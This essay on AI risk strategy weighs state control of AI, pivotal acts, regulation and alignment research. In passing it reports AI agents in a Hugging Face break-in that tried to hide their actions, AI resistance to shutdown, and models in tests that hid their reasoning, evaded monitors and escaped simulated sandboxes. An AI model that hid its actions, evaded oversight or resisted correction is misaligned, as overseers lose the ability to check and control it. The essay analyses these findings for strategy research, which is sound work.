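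His next attempt at secrecy worked better. After news of nuclear fission spread in January 1939, Szilárd urged other physicists to keep their results to themselves. Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that this probably left the Germans dependent on heavy water, which the Allies could cut off more easily. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to cooperate, and this alone undid most of what the others had achieved by keeping quiet. By late April he had published evidence that a chain reaction was possible, and a week after his second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes.

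In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of money, and it held the programme back for three years. When British scientists sent a report on how to build a bomb, its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and the two of them pressed Washington to act. The United States spent $15 million in the three years before it fully committed to the programme and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

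Szilárd's letter therefore did less than the popular story suggests. Grace finds that the uranium committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration, while Ord credits Szilárd with the largest role in getting the government involved. Both can be right, because a letter can start a small programme that someone else expands. Oliphant was also a persistent outsider, so the case still supports the idea that advisers can set off a state project, though not the idea that one letter is enough.

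The scientists then found they had very little say in how the government would use the bomb. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the scientists in Chicago, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr interested Roosevelt in a plan to avoid an arms race by making the Soviet Union a partner, but Churchill rejected it. Szilárd prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945, but Roosevelt died before Szilárd could deliver it. In June Szilárd and colleagues in Chicago signed the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. The Nuclear Museum doubts that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ever saw the report, and the committee advising on the bomb had already recommended using the weapon without warning.

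Szilárd's last attempt was a petition in July. According to the Nuclear Museum, it opposed atomic attacks on Japan at least until the Japanese had seen detailed terms and had a chance to surrender. About 70 scientists signed it, but it may never have reached President Truman. By then Szilárd had few allies among the people running the project. General Leslie Groves, its director, had once wanted to imprison him as a security risk, but Stimson prevented it, according to Physics Today (1987).

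This is strong evidence that people who help start a state project can lose control of it. But officials had scientific advisers on both sides and could take the advice they preferred. The government's own scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb.

At first, Szilárd and the government also shared the goal of getting the bomb before Hitler did. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason, but the project carried on. Even the original reason was partly mistaken. *Are you really in a race?* argues that Szilárd and his colleagues pushed for a sprint against a German project that was never a serious rival. Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. Ord is more forgiving, because the scientists could not have known this at the time and the danger looked real.

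We can't tell from one wartime case what would happen with AI. Advisers have sometimes kept their influence, as the biologist Matthew Meselson did when he helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons in 1969. But American generals had little use for those weapons. Governments may soon badly want frontier AI, and an adviser who asks one to give it up would be in a position closer to Szilárd's in 1945.

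### Objections to the nuclear comparison

American officials have embraced the comparison with the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme to race to advanced AI, and the next year the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the analogy is misdirecting policy. She objects to what it implies about command, safety and how to organise development.

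Gibbons allows that the comparison with nuclear weapons has some value on the question of command. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a missile does its damage within the hour, while a model does most of its damage later, through the people who use it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of a public release. Controls modelled on a launch order would therefore guard one decision and neglect what happened afterwards. Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a wartime sprint would provide little of either. Her worry about sole authority also counts against a government takeover, which could move the decision from several executives to one president.

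The historian Adam Tooze adds in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic version of his *Financial Times* column, that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy and began an era of publicly funded university research, which the Trump administration strongly opposes. The leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. If Tooze is right, the American state may be less able to run such a project today than it was in 1942.

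### State control in 2026

Tooze notes that the White House has also tied the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to connect national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data on a shared AI platform so that AI can speed up research. This state project uses AI but leaves the frontier companies in private hands.

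A contract dispute came closer to state control. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and that it threatened a contract worth up to $200 million.

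Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that they were "illegal and baseless" and that the government had been punishing the company for criticising it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, only days before the designation Hegseth had proposed invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Lin pointed out that this would have treated the company as essential to national security. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March that the Pentagon had kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran during the dispute.

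The ruling protects a developer that criticises the government, but National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* stresses that officials may still choose another supplier. Lin used the Defense Production Act proposal as evidence of inconsistency and did not decide whether the government could use the act as proposed. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that a narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court on 28 August.

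The Pentagon was pressing for fewer limits, which is a reason to doubt that a state would make AI development more cautious. It had a respectable argument, since a private supplier has no obvious right to decide how an elected government fights its wars. But Anthropic could refuse and take the government to court because it was a separate company, whereas engineers with the same objections inside a national project could have done little more than write a petition.

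### For and against nationalisation

The best argument for nationalisation is that it could end the race between American companies. A single developer can postpone a risky training run without losing customers to a competitor, and a state can guard its models against foreign spies better than a company can. MIRI's team accepts both advantages, listing central control of safeguards and limited spread of the technology among the benefits of a national project. Voters can also remove a government, which they cannot do to the unelected heads of AI companies.

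However, a national project would replace a race between companies with a race between countries, and a government that controlled superintelligence might become hard to remove. It might also run the project badly, as Briggs's committee did when it wasted three years despite having the president's support.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that the heat of an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it could not. But wartime secrecy kept anyone outside the project from checking their work, and the scientists badly wanted the bomb to work. Ord compares this with a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, when scientists at Los Alamos had more time and knowledge but still made a calculation error, and the bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted. An AI project might make a comparable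 mistake about whether a new system was safe to run, and the independent evaluators whom companies have started to admit could well lose their access.

On the evidence of 2026, nationalisation looks like a poor choice for Americans who want restraint. Its main advantages depend on a government that wants to be careful, and the present one has mostly wanted speed and freedom to act as it chooses. This could change under a different administration, or if thieves began taking frontier models and the companies could not stop them. A government can also get much of the benefit by setting security standards and sending inspectors while leaving the companies private.

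### Questions to ask before drawing a state in

Suppose the ten-person organisation wants the US government to help AI companies protect their models from theft. That request is the first step in MIRI's route to a national project, though it sounds harmless.

The organisation's staff should first ask which office would hold control, and who might hold it after the next election. If a defence agency provides the help, it may expect a say in what the companies build. A civilian agency limited by law to security would have less room to expand. The organisation should assume it will have no influence over either agency once the programme is running, and ask whether it would still want the programme.

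Some steps are much easier to reverse than others. Congress can put an expiry date on a security programme. Moving researchers and models to a secret government site would be much harder to undo, because officials' budgets and careers would come to depend on keeping them there, and outsiders would no longer know enough to object. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the fear of a German bomb, its original justification, had passed.

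Rivals may also interpret the step differently from the people who proposed it. Chinese officials who see American laboratories placed under military security could reasonably conclude that a national project has begun, even if the only purpose is to stop theft. Reassuring them would be difficult. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a speculative scheme in which a country's own AI systems or weapons would automatically degrade if it broke its promises. Countries might cheat in such schemes, and the more damage a false alarm would do, the more certain a country would want to be that an adversary could not trigger one. A public, narrowly written security programme is less ambitious, but it would at least give foreign governments something to check.

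The last question is whether the step would shorten the time left. A state could not multiply spending on AI by 120, because private investors already spend so much, but it could combine several companies' chips and researchers in one project. If that cut the median wait for an intelligence explosion from three years to two, the chance of a two-year effort finishing in time would fall from 63% to 50%, assuming constant risk. Protection from theft probably wouldn't shorten the wait by itself. It might even gain time, because a leading company has less reason to hurry if nobody can steal its models, but the company would have no duty to slow down unless the organisation had also asked for that.

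## Judging what technical work would have to achieve

A donor who worries about setting off a state project might prefer to fund research without involving officials. A research team could fully succeed in making its own company's AI do what its operators intend and still leave everyone exposed to the next company's AI. What the research has to achieve therefore depends on how soon other developers catch up, and on whether anyone can stop them or defend against what they build.

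### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* asks for less than many readers assume. He would accept a powerful AI that did something decisive with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He expects them to have neither, for reasons that build on each other:

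1. One company's safe AI does nothing about unsafe AI elsewhere. A sponge is perfectly safe too, he remarks, and it would not stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later.
2. Rivals catch up quickly. He guesses that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be.
3. While only one or a few developers have such systems, somebody must therefore use one for a pivotal act that stops the others.
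4. If people could do this without advanced AI, they could do it today. They can't, partly because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. So the AI has to do something people could not work out for themselves.
5. An AI that able is dangerous unless its developers have aligned it. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its design keeps it from melting down.
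6. The developers have to get this right on the first attempt that matters, because a bad enough failure leaves nobody to make a second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs. He doesn't recommend doing this, and chose it as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would need to be to carry out a pivotal act.

He also argues that developers can't solve the problem through training or inspection. They can train an AI only where its mistakes are survivable, which rules out repeated failed attempts at a task like burning GPUs, so its good behaviour has to carry over to a situation quite unlike its training. They also can't approve the AI's plan by reading it. If they could foresee all the plan's effects, the AI would know no more than they do about that part of the world, and they wouldn't need it.

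The fourth step looks like the weakest. It assumes people lack the necessary ideas, when they may only lack time and staff. For example, engineers know how to make most software much harder to break into, but rewriting the software that runs hospitals and power grids would take decades. Millions of AI workers no cleverer than a good engineer might do it in a year, and people could check samples of the work. Yudkowsky would reply that secure hospitals don't stop a rival from building a superintelligence. That is true, but the objection relies on the third step, which assumes that somebody has to stop the rivals and that no amount of protection against them would be enough.

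### An AI aligned for one task

Some people at MIRI hoped to avoid most of the problem by building an AI that people could trust with a single task. Its operators would choose the task, plan as much of it as they could, and leave only the rest to the AI.

Critics often miss the purpose of a minimal pivotal act, which is to give the operators a concrete plan so that they don't have to leave the decision to an AI whose judgement they can't yet trust. One reader of *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a 2023 post by Otto Barten, imagined a company explaining that its AI would save the world by doing "something", and that nobody knew what. Other readers objected that people look for a minimal pivotal act to avoid this situation.

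Yudkowsky thinks both ways of keeping such an AI limited are likely to fail. The first is to restrict its abilities, so that it is superhuman at designing tiny machines, for example, but poor at everything else. He argues that the methods that solve hard problems also solve related ones, and that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

The other way is to limit what the AI tries to do, so that it accepts correction and lets people switch it off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't then achieve that goal. Yudkowsky likens the attempt to teaching a system the general rules of arithmetic and then teaching it that 222 plus 222 is 555. MIRI tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one. Yudkowsky still considers this approach less hopeless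 than building an AI whose values are good enough for it to run the world unsupervised.

The Hugging Face break-in is a small example of the difficulty. It is poor evidence of how OpenAI's products behave, because some safeguards were off, but it shows that giving a capable system a narrow assignment, in this case a test, doesn't by itself keep its actions narrow.

### Barten's case for putting regulation first

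Barten works on extinction risks at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. He accepts Yudkowsky's point that one safe AI is not enough, and asks what follows if no developer intends to carry out a pivotal act. He can think of three things that would keep people safe in the long run:

- Developers align a powerful AI, and it performs a pivotal act.
- Governments limit access to advanced AI for as long as necessary.
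- Defence beats offence, so that aligned AI systems can protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely.

In 2023 Barten saw no leading developer, think tank or government planning a pivotal act. The developers were proposing rules to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. He argues that the world would need such rules even if somebody solved alignment, since careless or malicious people could still run a superintelligence without the safeguards. He adds that if governments can deny advanced AI to almost everyone, they can deny it to everyone, which would remove the danger even if nobody solves alignment. He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation and leave alignment to the companies that hope to profit from it.

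Events since then fit his description of the companies. Their leaders spent 2026 discussing auditors and pacing, and none has announced a pivotal act. However, a commenter on his post pointed out that a company planning one would be unlikely to announce it.

The step from "almost everyone" to "everyone" is harder than Barten suggests. A leading company may welcome a law that restrains its rivals but fight one that shuts down its own research. If the law exempts a few companies, a misaligned superintelligence at one of them would be as deadly as one built anywhere else, so alignment still matters. Barten would make the exempt companies prove that their systems are safe, but working out what would count as proof is also alignment research. His argument shows that alignment isn't enough, but it makes alignment unnecessary only if governments ban superintelligence completely and keep the ban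 in force.

One commenter doubted that they could do so without unacceptable sacrifices. A regime able to prevent unauthorised AI for centuries would have to be more stable than any state so far, and its surveillance would work equally well against dissidents. Barten replied that some industries and researchers would lose some freedom, as they often do under regulation, but that democracy and free expression would survive. His answer is plausible while dangerous AI requires enormous data centres, but it becomes less plausible as the necessary computing power gets cheaper and inspectors have to look in more places.

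### Dewey's earlier list

Daniel Dewey reached similar options in *Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff* (2016). He starts by observing that if every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the period of risk. If each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of having avoided one after 20 projects is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 1% per project, the chance falls to half after 69 projects.

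Dewey identifies four kinds of strategy that might end the period of risk. The first is international coordination, which corresponds to Barten's regulation. The others are a "sovereign" AI that prevents catastrophes on its own judgement, a project whose members direct AI to do the same, and some other decisive technological advantage. These last three depend on one actor getting far ahead, so they are close to Barten's pivotal act. Barten's third option, defence by aligned systems while dangerous ones continue to appear, does not clearly fit any of the four kinds. Dewey was writing about very fast progress, which would leave defenders little time to prepare.

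The arithmetic partly supports Barten, because any constant risk, however small, adds up if nothing ends it. But he shouldn't dismiss alignment research. If better methods cut the risk from 5% per project to 0.5%, the chance of getting through 20 projects rises from 36% to 90%. That could give governments the time they need to agree on a permanent solution.

### Obedient AI in many hands

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argues that even perfectly obedient AI might end in disaster. Herd, an alignment researcher, expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because that seems easier to achieve than good values and because the people in charge of AI projects like power. If progress is fairly slow, these early systems won't be able to build machines that melt GPUs. They would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones, and the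 attempt could fail or start a nuclear war. Their owners may well hesitate while more people get AGIs of their own.

Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with new players constantly joining. Anyone could tell an AGI to hide, build factories, improve itself and develop weapons, and whoever did so first would probably win. The most ruthless owner is likely to move first, because decent people are slower to order an attack that might kill millions. Nuclear weapons have created a similar standoff without a catastrophe, but only nine states have them.

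A commenter objected that if the first attack wins, a pivotal act can't be all that difficult, since an attack that prevents anyone else from building AGI is itself a pivotal act in the looser sense of stopping rivals. Herd agreed that the attack and the pivotal act need the same abilities, but he worries about who will use them. He also thinks a pivotal act can succeed and still be very bloody.

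After the discussion, Herd thought people might survive for a while with a handful of AGIs under the control of a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hopes the first groups to have AGI will see the danger, declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely and use their systems to enforce the agreement, which amounts to Barten's regulation with AI enforcing it. He also wrote that he was unsure whether to keep helping with alignment until he better understood its likely consequences.

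How much to trust this scenario depends on the weapons available. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre argues that a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary only if conflict between AI systems meets two conditions. First, either attack must be easier than defence or superior intelligence must matter more than superior resources. Second, attackers must be able to prepare with few resources or in secret. Tyre fears that both conditions are likely to hold, because attackers choose the weapon and will pick one that meets them if it exists.

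### Whether aligned AI could defend everyone

A commenter on Barten's post gave the best reply to this pessimism. If developers align an AI well enough to let it do research and run industry and security forces, it could advance to the limits of technology and build an industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A misaligned AI that appeared later might be just as clever but would start with almost nothing.

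The defenders could block engineered diseases with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation. They could spend far more than any attacker on finding software flaws, and meet each nuclear missile with millions of drones and interceptors. If nobody could defend against some weapon, such a large civilisation would discover it first and could then enforce a ban on that weapon alone. The world would need a lasting ban on AI only if technical alignment failed.

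The commenter also thought alignment research could help bring about regulation. Governments hold back from extreme measures mostly because they are unsure how dangerous misalignment is, so research that studies the risk and, if it is high, demonstrates that may be the most effective way to persuade them to act.

Barten answered that an AI aligned with people can expand only as fast as they allow. He thought most people would be frightened by an alien power growing in space, whatever its makers promised, and would want to restrain it. He was also unsure that an AI able to take over the world could also build industry in space. He didn't dispute that a big enough lead would protect everyone. The two disagree about whether an aligned AI would get such a lead before a dangerous rival appeared, and Barten expects politics to prevent the AI from getting it.

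In the next reply, the commenter says that growth that fast could let one country safely disarm its nuclear rivals, who would see this coming. Governments would have to either reach agreements they could verify or trust, or rush to expand first. A defence that works by outgrowing everyone therefore looks rather like a pivotal act to a rival government, even if nobody attacks.

Barten also disagreed about governments. In his experience, people readily believe that an AI might not share their interests but doubt that it will be powerful enough to take over. Events in 2026 give both sides some support. Burnham cited a letter that warned about weak safety techniques, while Washington reacted to evidence of power in the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Before a research group designs a demonstration, it should find out whether a particular official doubts that an AI might have different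 interests or that it will be powerful enough to take over.

### The balance between attack and defence

Barten returned to the third option two years later with Sammy Martin. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), they point out that a defensive AI with human owners has to obey the law. A private security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but do little elsewhere. A police AI could act only after somebody broke the law, and only on its own territory. An army's AI could act abroad, but would risk starting a war. An attacking AI could ignore all these limits, steal money, and copy itself onto any server it could break into. Defenders would also have some advantages, such as public trust, legal access to money, and the cooperation of the authorities.

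Barten and Martin recommend several layers of imperfect defences, so that one catches what another misses. This works only if an attacker has to get through all of them. If success in a single area, such as biology, is enough for a takeover, defenders have to hold every area. If there were ten such areas and defenders had an independent 95% chance of holding each, they would have about a 60% chance of holding all ten. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, so solving alignment might still leave a threat to human survival.

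*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* holds that a defensive AI needs at least all the abilities an attacker would need to threaten human survival. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* extends the idea to resources. If people keep their own AI on Earth and a hostile one escapes into space, the hostile AI could eventually direct an asteroid at the planet or build a giant laser. A commenter thought that defenders could destroy such a laser with a projectile, using few resources. That might stop being true once the hostile AI had gathered far more energy than Earth can supply. If the thesis is right, developers who rely on defence still face the hard part of *AGI Ruin*, which is aligning a system powerful enough to be deadly.

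Computer security is the only area with much evidence, and experts disagree even there. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that although AI has traditionally helped defenders, newer models may favour attackers, who need to succeed only once. In *Deception and Detection* (2025), Maschmeyer expects defenders to gain more, because AI models are good at recognising patterns, which defence relies on, but bad at the creative deception that attacks require.

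The Hugging Face incident weakens Maschmeyer's premise about deception, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. A model that finds old flaws in software helps whoever gets to them first, and developers can give defenders early access. But human bodies can't be patched like software, so even if defenders had the advantage in software, that would not show they could also stop an engineered disease.

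### Where the technical route stands

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

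Current systems do much of the work of AI research and have proved famous theorems, apparently without being able to cause a catastrophe by themselves. AI can therefore do more useful work at a fairly safe level of capability than one might expect from Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin*, and some of that work could be alignment research. But he warned people not to rely on safety that comes from weakness. That safety disappears as the models improve, and they are improving faster than before.

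The main tool for monitoring AI systems is also getting less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at following instructions to control what their reasoning shows. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier models did. The institute doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

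The models in these tests were following instructions, so the results measure what they can do, not what they would do without being told to. The results are still bad news for anyone who hopes to use AI systems for alignment research, because people would have to rely on work they can't fully check from systems they are becoming less able to monitor. A research group whose method will take three years to develop should also ask whether it would work on a model with no visible reasoning, since companies may be using such models by then.

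### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI had worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, and its reasons for prioritising policy accumulated over several years. In its 2020 strategy update, it announced that the main research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their focus. *AGI Ruin* followed in 2022.

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked its new priorities as policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI planned to continue some technical work, but doubted it would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. In the terms used here, MIRI judged that alignment research had a lead time much longer than the time left, and that only governments could extend that time.

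*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on a website for the book, goes further and argues that it makes no difference whether well-meaning people win the race, because nobody knows how to give an AI the preferences they intend. It compares AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of Chernobyl, who at least had safety manuals and a well-understood reactor. It says the main obstacle to stopping is that world leaders don't realise the danger, and that this has begun to change.

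MIRI's experience is good evidence about its own kind of research, which looked for a mathematical theory of safe agents before anyone had built one. It is weaker evidence about work on existing models, which mostly began later and has produced tools that companies use. MIRI's change of course also depends on its belief that extinction is the default. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe without further work, and that better monitoring could cut it to 7%, has a strong reason to keep doing technical work. Still, MIRI had strong reasons to believe in its research and concluded that it would not finish in time, so applicants with similar plans should be able to explain why theirs will.

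### A checklist for research proposals

Dewey's arithmetic shows how much the value of a safety method depends on how many developers adopt it. Suppose each of the same 20 projects has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a method cuts this to 0.5% for any project that adopts it. If only its inventor adopts it, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 36% to 38%. If 18 of the 20 adopt it, the chance rises to 82%. The other two then account for more than half of the remaining risk, and probably only a law could make them adopt it.

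A donor can therefore sort technical proposals by who would act on the results:

| Who would act on the result | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own developer | Does the method depend on one company's private models or tools? Would the company publish it? Is that company likely to build the most dangerous systems first? | A monitor fitted to one company's internal agents |
| Other developers | Does the method work on other companies' models? Does it cost little, or make the product better? Could a regulator require it? | A cheap, published test for deception |
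| Governments | Can outsiders repeat the experiment? Does it address what officials actually doubt? Can the company withhold the crucial part? | A demonstration that models evade their monitors |

Research in the first row can still be valuable if the developer is far ahead, because its systems will be the first dangerous ones. This is also the research the developer can most easily fund itself, so a donor should ask why it needs outside money.

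For the second row, the best precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers helped to develop it, and nearly every company adopted it because it made chatbots more useful. It also made them more profitable, which probably sped up the race. A method that slows a model down or makes it refuse more requests will spread less easily, even if it protects people well, and its inventors may need a legislator's help to get it adopted.

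The third row best suits a ten-person organisation without access to the companies' most advanced models. It can test the public models, publish everything and let officials' own experts repeat the work. Officials have little reason to trust a group whose experiments always give alarming results, so its staff should write down beforehand which result would mean that the danger is smaller than they thought, and publish that result too if they find it.

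## Deciding who should take a decisive step

Most plans that could count as pivotal acts override somebody, such as the owner of the GPUs, a company that wants to keep training models, or a government that disagrees. A group with a workable plan therefore has to decide whether it may carry the plan out alone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky more or less leaves this decision to whoever first builds a powerful enough AI. Some people who largely share his view of the danger think that is a mistake.

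### Critch's case against planning to act alone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made the best-known objection in two 2022 posts criticising the idea that an AI company should plan to shut down every other AGI project by force once it has AGI of its own. He defines force broadly, to include hacking rivals and destroying their data, sending out tiny robots to wreck their chips, threatening them until they close, and running automated media campaigns that get them closed by legal means.

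Critch thinks the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm years before anyone can act on it. A company planning one has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will stop wanting to work with it. An "us against the world" spirit is also hard to maintain as staff come and go. A new recruit with ordinary opinions looks like an outsider, and colleagues wonder who might betray the plan. The chief executive also has to worry that an engineer who would break into other people's property for the greater good might leave with the company's AI on a thumb drive.

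If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Those competitors will probably have heard about the plan from former employees, so they will fear for their physical safety as well as their market share and will race to get such a system first.

Nobody can check these predictions directly, because no company has announced such a plan. The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample to the prediction about cohesion, since it kept thousands of people working on a weapon for years. But it was a government project during a war, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Critch's prediction about racing is more convincing, because it requires only that rivals learn of the plan and believe it.

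### Showing the evidence to outsiders

Critch had heard dozens of people argue for such a plan on the grounds that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one. Both premises also appear in *AGI Ruin*.

Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say "the world" lets the other projects continue. He denies that the first group to build AGI must therefore destroy the others' hardware, because it does not have to stop them itself. On the way to AGI, the group will probably develop other abilities that influential outsiders did not believe were possible. It can demonstrate these to the outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

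John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation, but they had not banned it. He thought AI would be harder to regulate, because everyone already understands the danger of a plague and nobody expects to get rich from one. Another commenter replied that governments might react more strongly to a machine that could overthrow them than to a disease that mostly threatens individuals.

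The events of 2026 support both sides, because they show that outsiders can be persuaded to act and still do much less than the situation requires. The White House responded within months to evidence of what AI systems could do, as Critch would have hoped, but with an accord that has no legal force.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware quickly in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. He suggests non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, which would be better than bombing. But he objects to AI companies planning to build this capability, partly because an AGI that directed such an attack might be deceiving its owners.

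Yudkowsky called the shared version obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which should be vastly easier.

### The pivotal process and Bensinger's reply

In his second post, Critch argues for a pivotal process, in which many actors bring about the decisive change together. His example is a worldwide "immune system" against dangerous AI, for which some companies would design the pulse devices and several states would install them on their own territory. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult and does not promise that humanity will manage it. He argues only that this approach is safer and more practical than having one laboratory attempt everything.

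Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, replied under the post. He too wanted alternatives to melting GPUs, and would choose a process if it were the plan most likely to succeed. But he didn't want people to rule out single acts before examining them properly. He thought public discussion of AGI already suffered because people softened their views to sound respectable, and that a norm treating some strategies as villainous would make this worse.

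This objection is sound when applied to discussion. Researchers can study a plan without any company adopting it, and if a pivotal act did turn out to be necessary, it would be better to have thought about it calmly beforehand. The objection does little to weaken Critch's main claim, which is about what companies intend. But discussion and intention are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because some of the people who discuss these plans work at AI companies, and Critch wanted people to stop joking about the plans.

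Bensinger also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A choice can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests it had not approved. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but more people came to harm because there were too few tests. Similarly, a company that gives up pivotal acts makes itself less dangerous but may leave the world in just as much danger from everyone else.

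That distinction still holds, and it applies to any company that cites its own restraint as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that acting alone is better. Showing that would require comparing the two approaches' chances of success, taking into account the damage Critch describes. Wentworth thought that aiming for a single act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude even after counting that damage, but he gave no calculation.

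Bensinger also expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless somebody completed a pivotal act or process first, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones. He welcomed efforts to slow the whole field before a careful project began building its AGI, but he thought any unnecessary step after that point would be suicidal.

Bensinger's point is a strong objection to voluntary restraint but a much weaker one to a binding rule, provided governments can apply the rule to careless companies too. Suppose a careful company has a six-month lead and spends eight months getting other people's consent. The company loses its lead if only it has to get consent, but keeps it if a law imposes the same eight-month delay on everyone.

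### The unilateralist's curse

One commenter on Critch's first post suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that good people who find themselves able to commit one should do so. They could weigh the risk that their own AI is misaligned against the risk of waiting. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to think that teams would be systematically biased when weighing these risks.

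When any one of several teams can take a step alone, the team most optimistic about it decides whether it happens, so the result will be biased even if each team is unbiased. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It affects people with excellent motives as much as anyone else.

Suppose six actors, the number of companies that signed the White House accord, could each take an act that would be harmful. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good and taking it. The chance that all six judge correctly is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 47%. With twenty actors, it would be 88%.

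Requiring agreement changes this greatly, but it can also block a good act. In the last column of the table, each actor is assumed to have an 80% chance of recognising a good act.

| Who has to be in favour | Chance that a harmful act happens | Chance that a good act happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two | 11% | 99.8% |
| At least four | 0.1% | 90% |
| All six | 0.0001% | 26% |

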